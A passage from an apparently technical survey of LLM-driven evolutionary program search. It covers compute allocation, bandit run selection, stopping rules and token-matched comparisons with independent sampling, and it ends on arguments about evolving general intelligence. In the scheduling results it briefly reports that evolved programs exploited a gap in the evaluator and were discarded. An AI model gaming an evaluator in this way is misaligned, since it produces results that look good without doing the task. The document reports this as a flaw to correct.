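With 30 candidates and billions of weights, most of each update is noise. Hoy and colleagues explain why training still works. Most directions in which the weights can move have almost no effect on the task, so random movement in those directions does little harm to the score. Meanwhile, the few useful directions receive a consistent push. The random part makes the weights drift over a distance of about

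α × √(dT/N)

where d is the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the number of candidates per round. In their experiment, α was 0.00075, d about four billion, T 100 and N 30, which gives a distance of 87. The measured distance was 87.3. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 and reached about the same accuracy.

The drift can affect abilities that the fitness function does not measure. After training on four tasks in sequence with evolution strategies, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. With GRPO, it rose slightly to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Running 300 rounds per task instead of 100 improved accuracy on each new task but caused marked losses on the earlier ones. Spare parallel hardware could help reduce the drift, since according to the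 formula, evaluating four times as many candidates per round would halve it without adding rounds.

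## Dividing a fixed budget between runs, candidates and rounds

Parallel hardware makes a search finish sooner, but the designers still have to decide how to spend its budget. Width is the number of independent runs, of which they keep the best result. Breadth is the number of candidates in each round of a run, and depth is the number of rounds. Together they determine the size of the search:

number of candidates = width × breadth × depth

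With 512 calls to a language model, a search could make all 512 candidates in one round, make 32 in each of 16 rounds, or divide the calls among eight runs of 64 rounds, with one candidate per round. More rounds let candidates build on earlier ones, more candidates per round give each round more chances of an improvement, and more runs protect the search if one gets stuck.

### Breadth against depth

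Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, measured this trade-off in LLM-driven evolution with five small open-weight models: four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. The first task was the 26-circle problem. The second, MinMaxDist, was to place 16 points in the plane so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible relative to the largest. The third, a Heilbronn problem, was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. A score of 1 roughly equals AlphaEvolve's published result.

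In each of a run's T rounds, the model made N candidates from the best program so far. The researchers tried budgets from 8 to 512 calls (up to 128 for the two smallest models), split each budget in many ways, and ran every split ten times. On the Heilbronn problem, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.34 with one round of 512 candidates and 0.67 with the best split. On circle packing, it averaged 0.989 with one round, so the best split could add only 0.01.

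Xing and colleagues summarise the results with a formula:

log(1 − V) = β₀ + a log T + b log N + c log T log N

V is the average score, so 1 − V is the gap to the best known result. The coefficients a and b describe how quickly the gap shrinks with more rounds or more candidates per round. If c is negative, extra rounds help more when each round has many candidates, and the best split tends to lie in the middle.

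For MinMaxDist and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the coefficients are β₀ = −0.590, a = −0.208, b = −0.290 and c = −0.106. With 16 rounds of 32 candidates, log T is 2.77 and log N is 3.47, which gives

log(1 − V) = −0.590 − 0.208 × 2.77 − 0.290 × 3.47 − 0.106 × 2.77 × 3.47 ≈ −3.19

The predicted gap is therefore e^(−3.19), or about 0.04. The table lists the predicted gaps for other ways of using 512 calls, with the measured averages where the study gives them.

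| Rounds | Candidates per round | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.09 | 0.056 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.04 | – |
| 64 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.052 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.059 |
| 256 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 512 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.180 |

The smallest measured gap for any split was 0.040. The researchers fitted the formula to these same experiments, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The formula is an empirical summary that covers only average scores below 0.97, and it makes a single round look worse than it was. The measured difference between one round of 512 candidates and the best split could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The evidence that 512 rounds of one candidate did poorly is much clearer.

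According to the formula, the best number of rounds here is about 15, but a designer doesn't need to find it exactly. Using twice or half as many rounds increases the predicted gap by only 5%, and using four times or a quarter as many increases it by about 23%. On circle packing, c is close to zero and the choice mattered even less for this model, since every split of 512 calls with a published average scored at least 0.988.

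### Larger models or more calls

Xing and colleagues also plotted the best average score at each budget against the computation that the model used. They estimate the computation for a call as

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

and leave out prompt tokens that the system has stored from an earlier call. The resulting curve, which they call the fitness–compute envelope, rises smoothly, with no sudden jumps.

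Larger models scored higher with the same number of calls, but most of that advantage disappeared when all models used the same amount of computation. The curves for the Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters nearly coincided on MinMaxDist. On circle packing, the curves for the two larger models also nearly coincided until they approached the maximum score. A model half the size could therefore roughly match a larger one by making about twice as many calls.

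This works only if the model is good enough for the task. The smallest Qwen model and Llama fell below the shared curve. Llama has about as many parameters as the middle Qwen model, but its best average on the Heilbronn problem was 0.25, compared with 0.67 for that Qwen model. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to score the extra candidates, and including it may still favour the larger model.

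### Population sizes in genetic programming

Random mutation allows much larger experiments. *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE* (Haut, Basin and colleagues, 2026) used a genetic-programming system for graphics processors to recover seven physics equations from data. Each run lasted 15 minutes and evaluated about 600 million programs, so a population ten times as large had about a tenth as many generations. Each population size had 30 runs per equation, or 210 in total.

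| Population | Attempts that found the equation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93 |
| 10,000 | 74 |
| 100,000 | 69 |
| 1 million | 82 |
| 5 million | 102 |
| 10 million | 112 |

Populations at both ends of this range did better than those in the middle, and populations outside it did worse. Populations of 100 succeeded only 60 times, partly because they left the graphics processor underused and evaluated 80% fewer programs. Populations of 100 million completed only six to nine generations and succeeded 17 times.

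The totals combine very different results for individual equations. Two of the seven are formulas for the electric field of a dipole, a pair of opposite charges. Populations of 1,000 often found one of them, while larger populations rarely did. Only populations of 5 and 10 million found the other consistently. Haut and colleagues suspect that many small improvements help in finding the first equation, while the second requires a wide search for a good starting point, but they did not test this.

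Other runs started with a large population and shrank it. Starting with 5 million programs and dropping to 100,000 after 19 generations solved every equation at least occasionally. Dropping from 1 million to 100 almost always solved the first dipole equation but never the second. Dropping from 5 million to 10,000 gave the most even results, with a success rate of around 20% on the hardest equation. For someone who doesn't know which kind of problem they have, that may be a better choice than the setting with the highest total.

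### Why identical runs end differently

A run can be unreliable even when its budget is split well between candidates and rounds. Xing and colleagues examined ten runs with identical settings, each with 512 rounds of one candidate, and found that the outcome depended heavily on which kind of program the model wrote first.

On MinMaxDist, a simple pattern of 5 points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one scores 0.960. Three of the ten runs ended with this pattern, and one of them found it in round 19. Six others settled on programs that called a numerical optimiser, and finished between 0.58 and 0.95. One of those six reached 0.675 in round 8 and did not improve in the remaining 504 rounds. A new candidate had to beat the current best immediately, so the run could not switch to an approach that needed refinement before it scored higher.

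On circle packing, numerical optimisers were the right approach. One run adjusted hand-written layouts for 437 rounds and reached a score of 0.82. Its first program with an optimiser, in round 438, scored 0.98.

Language models also tend to repeat themselves. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) removed selection and had models edit a program 300 times in a row. It reports that most of these chains kept returning to a small number of programs, although the extent varied with the model and the prompt. More rounds of the same run may therefore produce few new ideas.

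Separate runs give the search more chances to start well. If each run has a 30% chance of finding the right approach, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is 1 − 0.7^k, or 83% for five runs and 97% for ten. But more runs leave fewer calls for each, which may be too few if the right approach usually appears late.

### Moving calls between runs

Equal shares waste calls on runs that are clearly stuck. Xing and colleagues treat the problem as a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to try each machine often enough to judge it, without spending too much on the poor ones. Their method, called BaSE, works as follows:

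1. Start ten runs with one call each.
2. Use the scores so far, and the number of calls each run has received, to choose which run gets the next call.
3. Score the new candidate and add the result to that run's record.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the best candidate from any run.

They tried three standard rules for the second step. In the usual version of one of them, UCB, the next call goes to the run with the highest value of

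average score + √(2 log(total calls) / calls to this run)

Suppose a search has made 100 calls, and that run A has averaged 0.8 over 30 of them and run B 0.6 over five. A's value is about 1.35 and B's is about 1.96, so B gets the next call despite its lower average. B's advantage shrinks as it receives more calls. Another rule, Thompson sampling, randomly draws a plausible average for each run, with more spread for runs that have had fewer calls, and picks the run with the highest draw.

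With 512 calls, the reported mean score over eight combinations of model and task is 12.3% higher than that of the strongest of three island-based systems (OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve and ShinkaEvolve).

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Best island-based system for each combination | 0.799 |
| Single run with the best split for each combination | 0.817 |
| Ten runs that take turns | 0.844 |
| Ten runs with Thompson sampling | 0.886 |
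| Ten runs with the best bandit rule for each combination | 0.898 |

Almost half of the improvement comes from using ten runs, without any clever allocation. Part of the improvement in the last row also comes from choosing among three rules after seeing the results. Thompson sampling alone gives an improvement of about 11%. Roughly four-fifths of the total gain comes from the three tasks with Llama, where single runs were least reliable. One of those scores, 0.44 on the Heilbronn problem, has a standard error of 0.21.

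The savings in computation follow the same pattern. A single run needed 657 × 10¹⁵ operations to reach 0.95 reliably on MinMaxDist with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ten runs with randomly assigned calls needed 200 × 10¹⁵, and UCB needed 118 × 10¹⁵.

The number of runs also affects the results. With two runs, all three rules ended at 0.72 on this task, while with 5 to 20 they mostly reached 0.96. With 50, some results were worse because each run received too few calls. BaSE also sometimes did worse than a single run with a good split, so it is most useful when results vary a lot between runs and the designers don't know the best split.

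### Forty runs of two hundred rounds

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied width and depth on a larger scale. They compared OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, which also evolves its own method of selecting programs. They ran each system 40 times on each of five tasks, using GPT-5 mini, with 200 rounds per run and one candidate per round. They used the logs to calculate how well any smaller number of runs and rounds would have done on average.

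The entries below give the number of runs and the rounds per run that worked best on two of the tasks at a tenth of the full budget, or 800 candidates.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (scheduling work for language models) | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |

On PRISM, EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones. This difference matters little in practice, because one full-length run of either system averaged within 0.02 points of its best result from 40 runs, on a score of about 26. On Cloudcast, which is a better guide, all three systems did best with five to seven runs of more than 100 rounds.

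The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. These are the average scores for one run and the best scores from 40, with all 200 rounds:

| Task | System | One run | Forty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (× 10⁻³) | EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| | OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| | AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn triangle (× 10⁻²) | EvoX | 2.96 | 3.52 |
| | OpenEvolve | 2.93 | 3.39 |
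| | AdaEvolve | 3.04 | 3.50 |

EvoX was the worst choice for a single run on Cloudcast and the best choice for 40 runs. Such reversals happen because a single run depends on a system's typical result, while the best of many runs depends on its occasional very good ones. Suppose one system always scores 5, and another scores 8 one time in ten and 3 otherwise. The second averages 3.5 per run, but its expected best result is higher than 5 with five or more runs.

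The 40-run column is less certain than it looks. With 40 runs available, the best of 40 is the single highest score, so one lucky run can decide the order. The difference between 3.52 and 3.50 on the Heilbronn problem could easily reverse in a repeat experiment. The ranking on another task, transaction scheduling, is unreliable because the winning programs exploited a gap in the evaluator.

Splitting a fixed budget between more runs does not always give better results. Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models*, used ShinkaEvolve to find faster programs for least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear model to data. They divided 200 rounds between 1, 2, 5 or 10 runs, and also tried 200 independent samples. On one task, a single long run produced the fastest program, 1.15 times as fast as the best independent sample and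 1.23 times as fast as the result from two runs. On the other task, all the evolutionary settings did about equally well. The starting program was already a good modern method, which may have made a run less likely to start in the wrong direction.

When Pirazzini and Lange used several runs, they retimed each run's best program on separate data before choosing a winner. The ranking sometimes changed because the timings during the search were noisy. This kind of retest is more important in a wider search.

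### Counting costs instead of candidates

This section has so far counted every candidate equally, but candidates can differ a lot in cost. In *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the most expensive steps within a run on a signal-processing task cost four to six times as much as the cheapest, because prompts and answers varied in length and some calls needed retries. The same budget covered 53 rounds of AdaEvolve and 80 of EvoX, so a comparison after equal numbers of rounds would have favoured AdaEvolve, whose rounds cost more. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) proposes a similar correction in its title.

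Zhang and colleagues' system, CostAda, takes price into account when deciding which island gets the next call. It divides the improvement from each step by

1 + w × log(1 + cost relative to a typical call)

where w grows as the budget runs down. Suppose that half the budget is gone, so w is 0.5, and that two steps each improve the score by 0.03. One costs the typical amount and the other six times as much. They earn credits of 0.022 and 0.015. The adjustment is mild, since the second step costs six times as much but loses only a third of the credit.

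CostAda also changes how it credits improvements as a run progresses. Early on, an island gets credit for improving on its own best program, even if another island has a better one. Later, it gets little credit unless it improves on the best program overall, because a promising island has less time left to catch up.

The researchers tested CostAda on eight tasks with two models, with a budget of $1 per run for GLM-5 and $5 for GPT-5.4. CostAda had the best average result in all 16 combinations of task and model, and in 13 of them it matched the best rival's final result with half the budget or less. Each average covers only three runs, so the consistency across tasks is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

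Dividing the work between models can save money too. In *FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an expensive model proposes several strategies at once, and a cheap model writes and refines the programs. With $1 per run on the 26-circle problem, this system averaged 2.6354 over three runs, while the best of four rivals, which used only the expensive model, averaged 2.6181. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) adds that the choice of model for one call also affects later calls, because each new candidate changes the population those calls work from.

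FrugalEvo's developers measure progress by the area under a curve that plots the best score so far against money spent. This measure favors searches that improve early. It suits designers who may have to stop at any time, but final scores are a better measure for those who only want the best final design. On one Heilbronn problem, EvoX had a slightly higher average final score than FrugalEvo but a smaller area under the curve.

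### Stopping a run

A run that has stopped improving uses money that could pay for another one. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, propose a statistical rule for scores based on many right-or-wrong questions. In each round, the new candidate and the current best answer the same questions. For each question, X is 1 if only the new candidate is right, −1 if only the current best is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule keeps a running total, which starts at 1 and which each question multiplies by

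1 + λ(ε − X)

Here ε is the smallest average gain that justifies continuing, such as one percentage point, and λ controls how strongly the rule reacts. The total falls when new candidates do better and rises when they don't, and the run stops when the total reaches 20. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, each question on which nothing changes multiplies the total by 1.002, so about 1,500 such questions stop the run. The rule also starts a fresh total in every round, so that early successes don't delay the decision to stop. When the run stops, the rule returns the version from just before the improvements seem to have ended.

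A rule for stopping runs early saved between 48% and 92% of the tokens on three benchmarks. On one of them, the rule ended the run after 4 of 40 rounds, and the chosen version answered 82.4% of new questions correctly, compared with 82.0% for the full run.

Yin and colleagues assume that once a run stops producing worthwhile improvements, it will not produce more. The circle-packing run that made its breakthrough in round 438 shows how this assumption can fail. If late breakthroughs are possible, pausing a run and giving its calls to other runs is safer than ending it permanently.

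### A pilot study

Oved and colleagues write that nobody can yet predict the best split without trying many. A small pilot study can at least rule out poor choices. The following procedure combines their method with the other results above.

1. Set the total budget in money or hours, and keep part of it for retesting the best candidates.
2. Choose two or three breadths, each about four times the last, such as 2, 8 and 32. Make at least six runs with each, and record every score and its cost.
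3. For each run, note the best score after various numbers of rounds.
4. Calculate the expected best score for different numbers of runs, and compare splits that cost the same.
5. Repeat the calculation without the highest-scoring run. If the preferred split changes, the pilot is too small to decide between them.
6. Continue the pilot's runs at the chosen breadth, so that the money already spent is not lost. Move calls towards the more promising ones.
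7. Test the leading candidates again on data that the search has not used.

The fourth step uses a formula that avoids making new runs. Sort the scores of the n pilot runs from lowest to highest, as m₁ to mₙ. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the expected best score of k runs is the sum over all j of

mⱼ × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that the run in position j is the best of the k chosen. Here is an invented pilot with six runs at one breadth:

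| Run | Best after 25 rounds | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 73 |
| B | 60 | 78 | 85 |
| C | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| D | 80 | 84 | 86 |
| E | 55 | 60 | 61 |
| F | 68 | 75 | 79 |

If every round uses the same compute, 100 rounds could be divided into one long run, two runs of 50 rounds or four of 25. One long run has an expected score of 75.0, the average of the last column. For two runs of 50 rounds, the sorted scores are 60, 66, 72, 75, 78 and 84, and their weights are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, which gives an expected score of 77.8. Four runs of 25 rounds have an expected score of 76.5. Two runs look best, but the lead over four runs is only 1.3 points, and run D alone has two-thirds of the weight in the four-run calculation, so a second pilot could easily reverse the order.

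A pilot can't test more runs or rounds than it contains, and the best split may change as the budget grows. It is most useful for planning a larger search because it shows how much the runs differ and whether they are still improving at the end. If they have levelled off at very different scores, extra compute should go to more runs. If their scores are close together and still rising, it should go to more rounds. When the pilot gives no clear answer, five to ten runs with a moderate number of candidates per round is a reasonable default. This avoids the two clearest failures in these experiments, which are relying on one run that may get stuck and spreading the budget so thinly that no run can refine what it finds.

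## Testing whether evolution was worth its cost

A search can finish with an excellent design even if evolution contributed nothing. Given enough attempts, the language model might have written an equally good program without seeing any earlier ones. To test this, researchers can run independent sampling with the same budget and compare the best program from each method.

### A fair comparison

The following procedure combines the practices of several recent studies.

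1. Give both methods the same language model, task description, search space, evaluator and time limit per program. If one prompt contains expert hints, the other should too.
2. Draw a large pool of independent samples, and record the score and cost of each.
3. Run the evolutionary search at least five times. Record the cost of every model call, including retries.
4. Choose a total budget and work out how many samples or runs it buys. Calculate the expected best score for each method, using the formula from the pilot study above.
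5. Run the leading programs from both sides again, and discard any that exploit the evaluator.
6. Redraw the samples and runs at random, with replacement, a few thousand times. Repeat the fourth step each time to see how much the result varies.
7. Check whether either method was still improving at the end.

Several runs are necessary because a single run can easily rank competing systems wrongly. When Oved and colleagues resampled their 40 runs, adding runs made the ranking steadily more reliable, while adding rounds helped only late.

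Both the evolutionary system and the simpler methods it is compared with should also get some tuning. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted several of ShinkaEvolve's parameters because, with its default settings, it could not compete with their simple methods.

### Counting tokens

Researchers usually compare methods after an equal number of candidates, but an evolved candidate takes more tokens than an independent sample. The IBM team behind the 40-run experiments measured the difference in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026). They analysed the logs of 600 runs, 40 for each combination of three systems and five tasks, and drew 8,000 independent samples for each task. All the runs used GPT-5 mini.

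| Method | Tokens per candidate | Model calls per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 23,000 | 1.3 |
| EvoX | 27,000 | 1.8 |
| AdaEvolve | 33,900 | 1.5 |
| Independent sampling | 4,100–6,000 | 1 |

The figures for the three systems are averages over the tasks. Individual combinations of system and task ranged from about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per candidate, or roughly six times as many as a sample uses. Evolution uses more tokens mainly because its prompts are longer. They contain the program to be edited and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run, while a sampling prompt contains only the task description. Retries and the extra calls that some systems make to guide their search add to the difference.

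On the Heilbronn triangle problem, a sample uses about 4,100 tokens and an AdaEvolve candidate uses 34,121, so the token budget for one candidate would cover about eight samples.

- 8,000 samples × 4,100 tokens ≈ 33 million tokens
- 33 million ÷ 34,121 ≈ 960 AdaEvolve candidates, or not quite five runs of 200 rounds

If AdaEvolve also generated 8,000 programs, it would use about 273 million tokens. Its advantage over sampling is 32% when both generate the same number of programs and 23% when both use the same number of tokens.

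Two methods that use the same number of tokens can still differ in cost, because providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Suppose a sample takes 1,000 prompt tokens and 4,000 written tokens, an evolved candidate takes 24,000 prompt tokens and 6,000 written tokens, and written tokens cost eight times as much as prompt tokens. The evolved candidate then uses six times as many tokens as the sample but costs only about 2.2 times as much. A comparison at equal tokens may therefore give sampling the larger budget in dollars.

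The cost of scoring narrows the difference further. If writing a sample costs 1 unit, writing an evolved candidate costs 6 and scoring either costs s, the ratio of their total costs is

(6 + s) / (1 + s)

If scoring takes no compute, the ratio is 6. If scoring takes 20 times as much compute as writing a sample, as it might when each candidate has to train a neural network, the ratio is 1.24, so comparing by number of candidates is nearly fair.

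### Results at equal tokens

The table shows how much higher evolution's best score was than independent sampling's, first at equal candidates and then at equal tokens.

| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 31% → 27% | 33% → 28% | 32% → 23% |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | 2% → −1% | 5% → 5% | 6% → 5% |
| Packing 26 circles | 2% → 1% | 4% → 4% | 4% → 4% |
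| Transaction scheduling | 3% → 2% | 4% → 4% | 3% → 2% |
| PRISM (scheduling work for language models) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

At equal tokens, evolution scored higher than sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and system, and by 23 to 28% on three others, all on the Heilbronn problem. On the remaining pair, sampling came out slightly ahead, but within the margin of error. The researchers call these margins lower bounds, because sampling had nearly levelled off at this budget while evolution was still improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised the best score by less than 0.5% on three tasks and by 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem, but by 3.6% on Cloudcast, where sampling had not yet levelled off.

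Comparing by tokens instead of candidates reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%, a smaller change than the study's title suggests. Removing programs that exploited the transaction-scheduling evaluator was a much larger correction, because those programs had made AdaEvolve look five times as good as sampling.

A small percentage advantage can also matter a great deal. If a search scores 2.636 on the 26-circle problem and beats sampling by 4%, the samples score about 2.535. A simple 5 × 5 grid scores roughly the same, so the 4% is almost the whole difference between an obvious layout and the record.

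The size of the advantage also depends on the language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's advantage was 1 to 7% on circle packing and 17 to 26% on the Heilbronn problem, similar to the results with GPT-5 mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 53 to 59% on Cloudcast, 15 to 25% on transaction scheduling and 6 to 15% on PRISM. A test with one model therefore can't show whether evolution generally helps on a task.

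### Twenty dollars per problem

In their $20 comparison, Gideoni and colleagues matched ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and conditioned sampling by monetary cost instead of token count. They tested all three methods on nine problems, using Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge.

Conditioned sampling is a simple method that starts with 20 independently generated programs. It then picks three at random from those that ran successfully and prompts the model with them and their scores to write new programs. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch. Unlike evolution, it does not favour high-scoring programs when choosing which to show the model.

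| Problem (better direction) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
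| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangle (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

AlphaEvolve's results are only a reference point, as it probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

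All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while conditioned sampling beat it on four and lost on three. These results support the claim that independent sampling is competitive, and conditioned sampling more so, but they don't show that evolution is useless. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so another run could change several of these results.

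The simple methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because more of their programs could run in parallel.

In a separate test on ten difficult optimisation tasks, each method generated 50 programs per task. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks.

### Building only on the best program

Between independent sampling and a full evolutionary system lies a method that remembers a single program. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, describe it as follows:

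1. Ask the model for many edits of the best program so far, for example 64 or 512.
2. Score each edit once.
3. If the best edit scores at least as well as the current program, put it in that program's place.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The procedure is essentially hill climbing with large rounds, without islands, an archive or crossover. The table gives the best results with 512 edits per round, on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors.

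| Problem and model | Hill sampling | AlphaEvolve | Time | Programs written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles, gpt-oss-20b (higher is better) | 2.635983 | 2.635863 | 4 h 33 min | 7,168 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap, Mistral Small 3.1 (lower is better) | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 12 h | 35,840 |
| Sums and differences of sets, OLMo 3.1 (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1 h 13 min | 1,024 |

The circle-packing score equals the best known one to six decimal places, with a model of only 20 billion parameters.

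Beck and colleagues also compared hill sampling with repeated edits of the original program, giving each method three runs and the same number of model responses. Only versions of hill sampling reached the top scores on circle packing. On Erdős's problem, repeated editing had a high average, but none of its runs matched the best hill-sampling run. On sums and differences, every method reached the same top score in at least one run, so building on the best program brought no clear benefit.

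The researchers then tried to improve hill sampling on Erdős's problem by adding parts of more complex systems. They kept several top programs instead of one, added random or dissimilar programs, divided the search into 64 groups, and showed the model the output of earlier programs. None of these additions helped significantly, and each lowered the average result. With so few runs, though, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

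These results seem to conflict with the ShinkaEvolve experiment in which hill climbing stalled on circle packing. The size of the rounds may explain the difference. With 512 candidates per round, several may try a new approach, and only one of them has to score well immediately.

### Thirty variants and one simple baseline

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested the extra components on a much larger scale in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. Their baseline works like hill sampling, with 4 to 16 candidates per round. They compared it with variants that add components from OpenEvolve or TTT-Discover, a system that chooses parents by tree search. In total, they tested 30 setups on 12 model-problem pairs and generated more than 3.1 million candidates.

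The researchers ran the baseline 30 or 100 times on each pair and each of the other setups five times. They compared each setup's best score from its five runs with the best of five baseline runs drawn at random, and repeated the draw 100,000 times to estimate how often the baseline would do as well by luck.

The most successful setup usually edits the best program but edits a random earlier one 20% of the time. It beat the baseline on at least 7 of the 12 pairs in 91% of the draws. If the two methods were equal, a result this good would arise by chance about 2.3% of the time. But with about 30 setups to choose from, one such result is likely even if none is better than the baseline. Correcting for this raises the probability to 68%, so the result is no evidence that the setup is better in general.

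The complete OpenEvolve setups ranked lowest, beating the baseline on a majority of pairs in only 3% of the draws. They helped in one case, with GPT-OSS-20B on the Heilbronn problem. Assumpção and colleagues, by contrast, credit CodeEvolve's results to its components working together, and their system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched budgets. A component may well help on a particular task, but researchers have to test it on that task to find out.

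Gupta and colleagues' experiment shows that keeping the best program found so far is hard to improve on with more elaborate methods. It doesn't show that earlier results are useless, because the baseline also builds on them.

Early scores help somewhat in choosing between setups. The ranking of runs after a tenth of the budget predicted the final ranking poorly, with correlations between 0 and 0.47, but by the halfway point the correlation was above 0.7 on 11 of the 12 pairs. Starting 12 runs with different setups and cutting them to five, two and finally one gave an average score of 85.8%, compared with 84.4% for five full runs of the baseline with the same total budget.

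### AlphaEvolve's own test

The original AlphaEvolve paper reports a result in favour of evolution. Novikov and colleagues compared the full system with reduced versions, one of which had no evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time. That version did worse than the full system both on finding faster methods of matrix multiplication and on the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere.

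Both problems leave a lot of room for successive improvements. The matrix-multiplication program took 15 mutations to develop, and a model that always edits the starting program would have to make all those changes at once. On the sphere problem, the $20 searches reached at most 438, far below AlphaEvolve's 593.

The comparison uses the fraction of a fixed computing budget, which is fairer than counting candidates. But the paper doesn't convert this budget into tokens or money, so a reader can't work out how much of either the improvement required. It also doesn't compare AlphaEvolve with hill sampling, so the test supports building on earlier results but not AlphaEvolve's particular way of doing so.

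### Tasks that reward building on earlier results

Evolution has the clearest advantage on tasks where a good program can be improved many times. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* gives this explanation for the Heilbronn results. The explanation also fits the observation by Georgiev and colleagues that AlphaEvolve works best when there is a smooth score to climb.

Earlier results also help when first attempts rarely run. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests on ten machine-learning competitions, almost every program failed at first because of some detail of the data, so the researchers had to let both simple methods debug their programs repeatedly. Even then, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, on only two of the ten, while conditioned sampling did so on six.

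Evolution adds little when a fresh attempt is already about as good as the search can get, as on PRISM with GPT-5 mini, or when the starting program leads every candidate to search in the wrong place. For sums and differences of sets, the starting program looked only at whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets span a far larger range. With a different model, no starting program and a hint about the larger range, hill sampling's score rose from 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.

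A simple calculation can help decide when to switch from sampling to editing. Suppose that someone has drawn n independent samples. The next one has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of being the best so far, if there are no ties, because each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best. If an edit of the best program costs c times as much as a new sample, it offers more improvements for the money when its chance of success is above

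c / (n + 1)

| Samples already drawn | Chance needed if an edit costs 6 times as much | Chance needed if it costs 1.24 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 11% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.12% |

Sampling is therefore a sensible way to start when scoring takes little compute, and editing becomes more attractive as new samples stop beating the best program so far. After 1,000 samples, if an edit takes six times as much compute as a sample, 500 edits should produce about three improvements to match sampling. This rule somewhat undervalues editing, because each success also gives the next edit a better program to work from.

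## Natural evolution as a guide to the compute needed and the goals that result

The searches above each improved a program or network at a particular task. Natural evolution also works by variation and selection, and it produced human intelligence. Some philosophers and forecasters therefore argue that enough evolutionary search on computers could produce general intelligence too, and try to estimate how much it would take. Others treat natural evolution as a warning about the goals that could result, because it selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people want many other things.

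### The argument for feasibility

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument as a series of premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it doesn't take extraordinary luck.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match the selection that evolution applied.
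4. Therefore, people will before long be able to evolve human-level intelligence on computers.

Nobody in this debate disputes the first premise. The second depends on whether Earth was lucky, and the third on how much computation evolution did.

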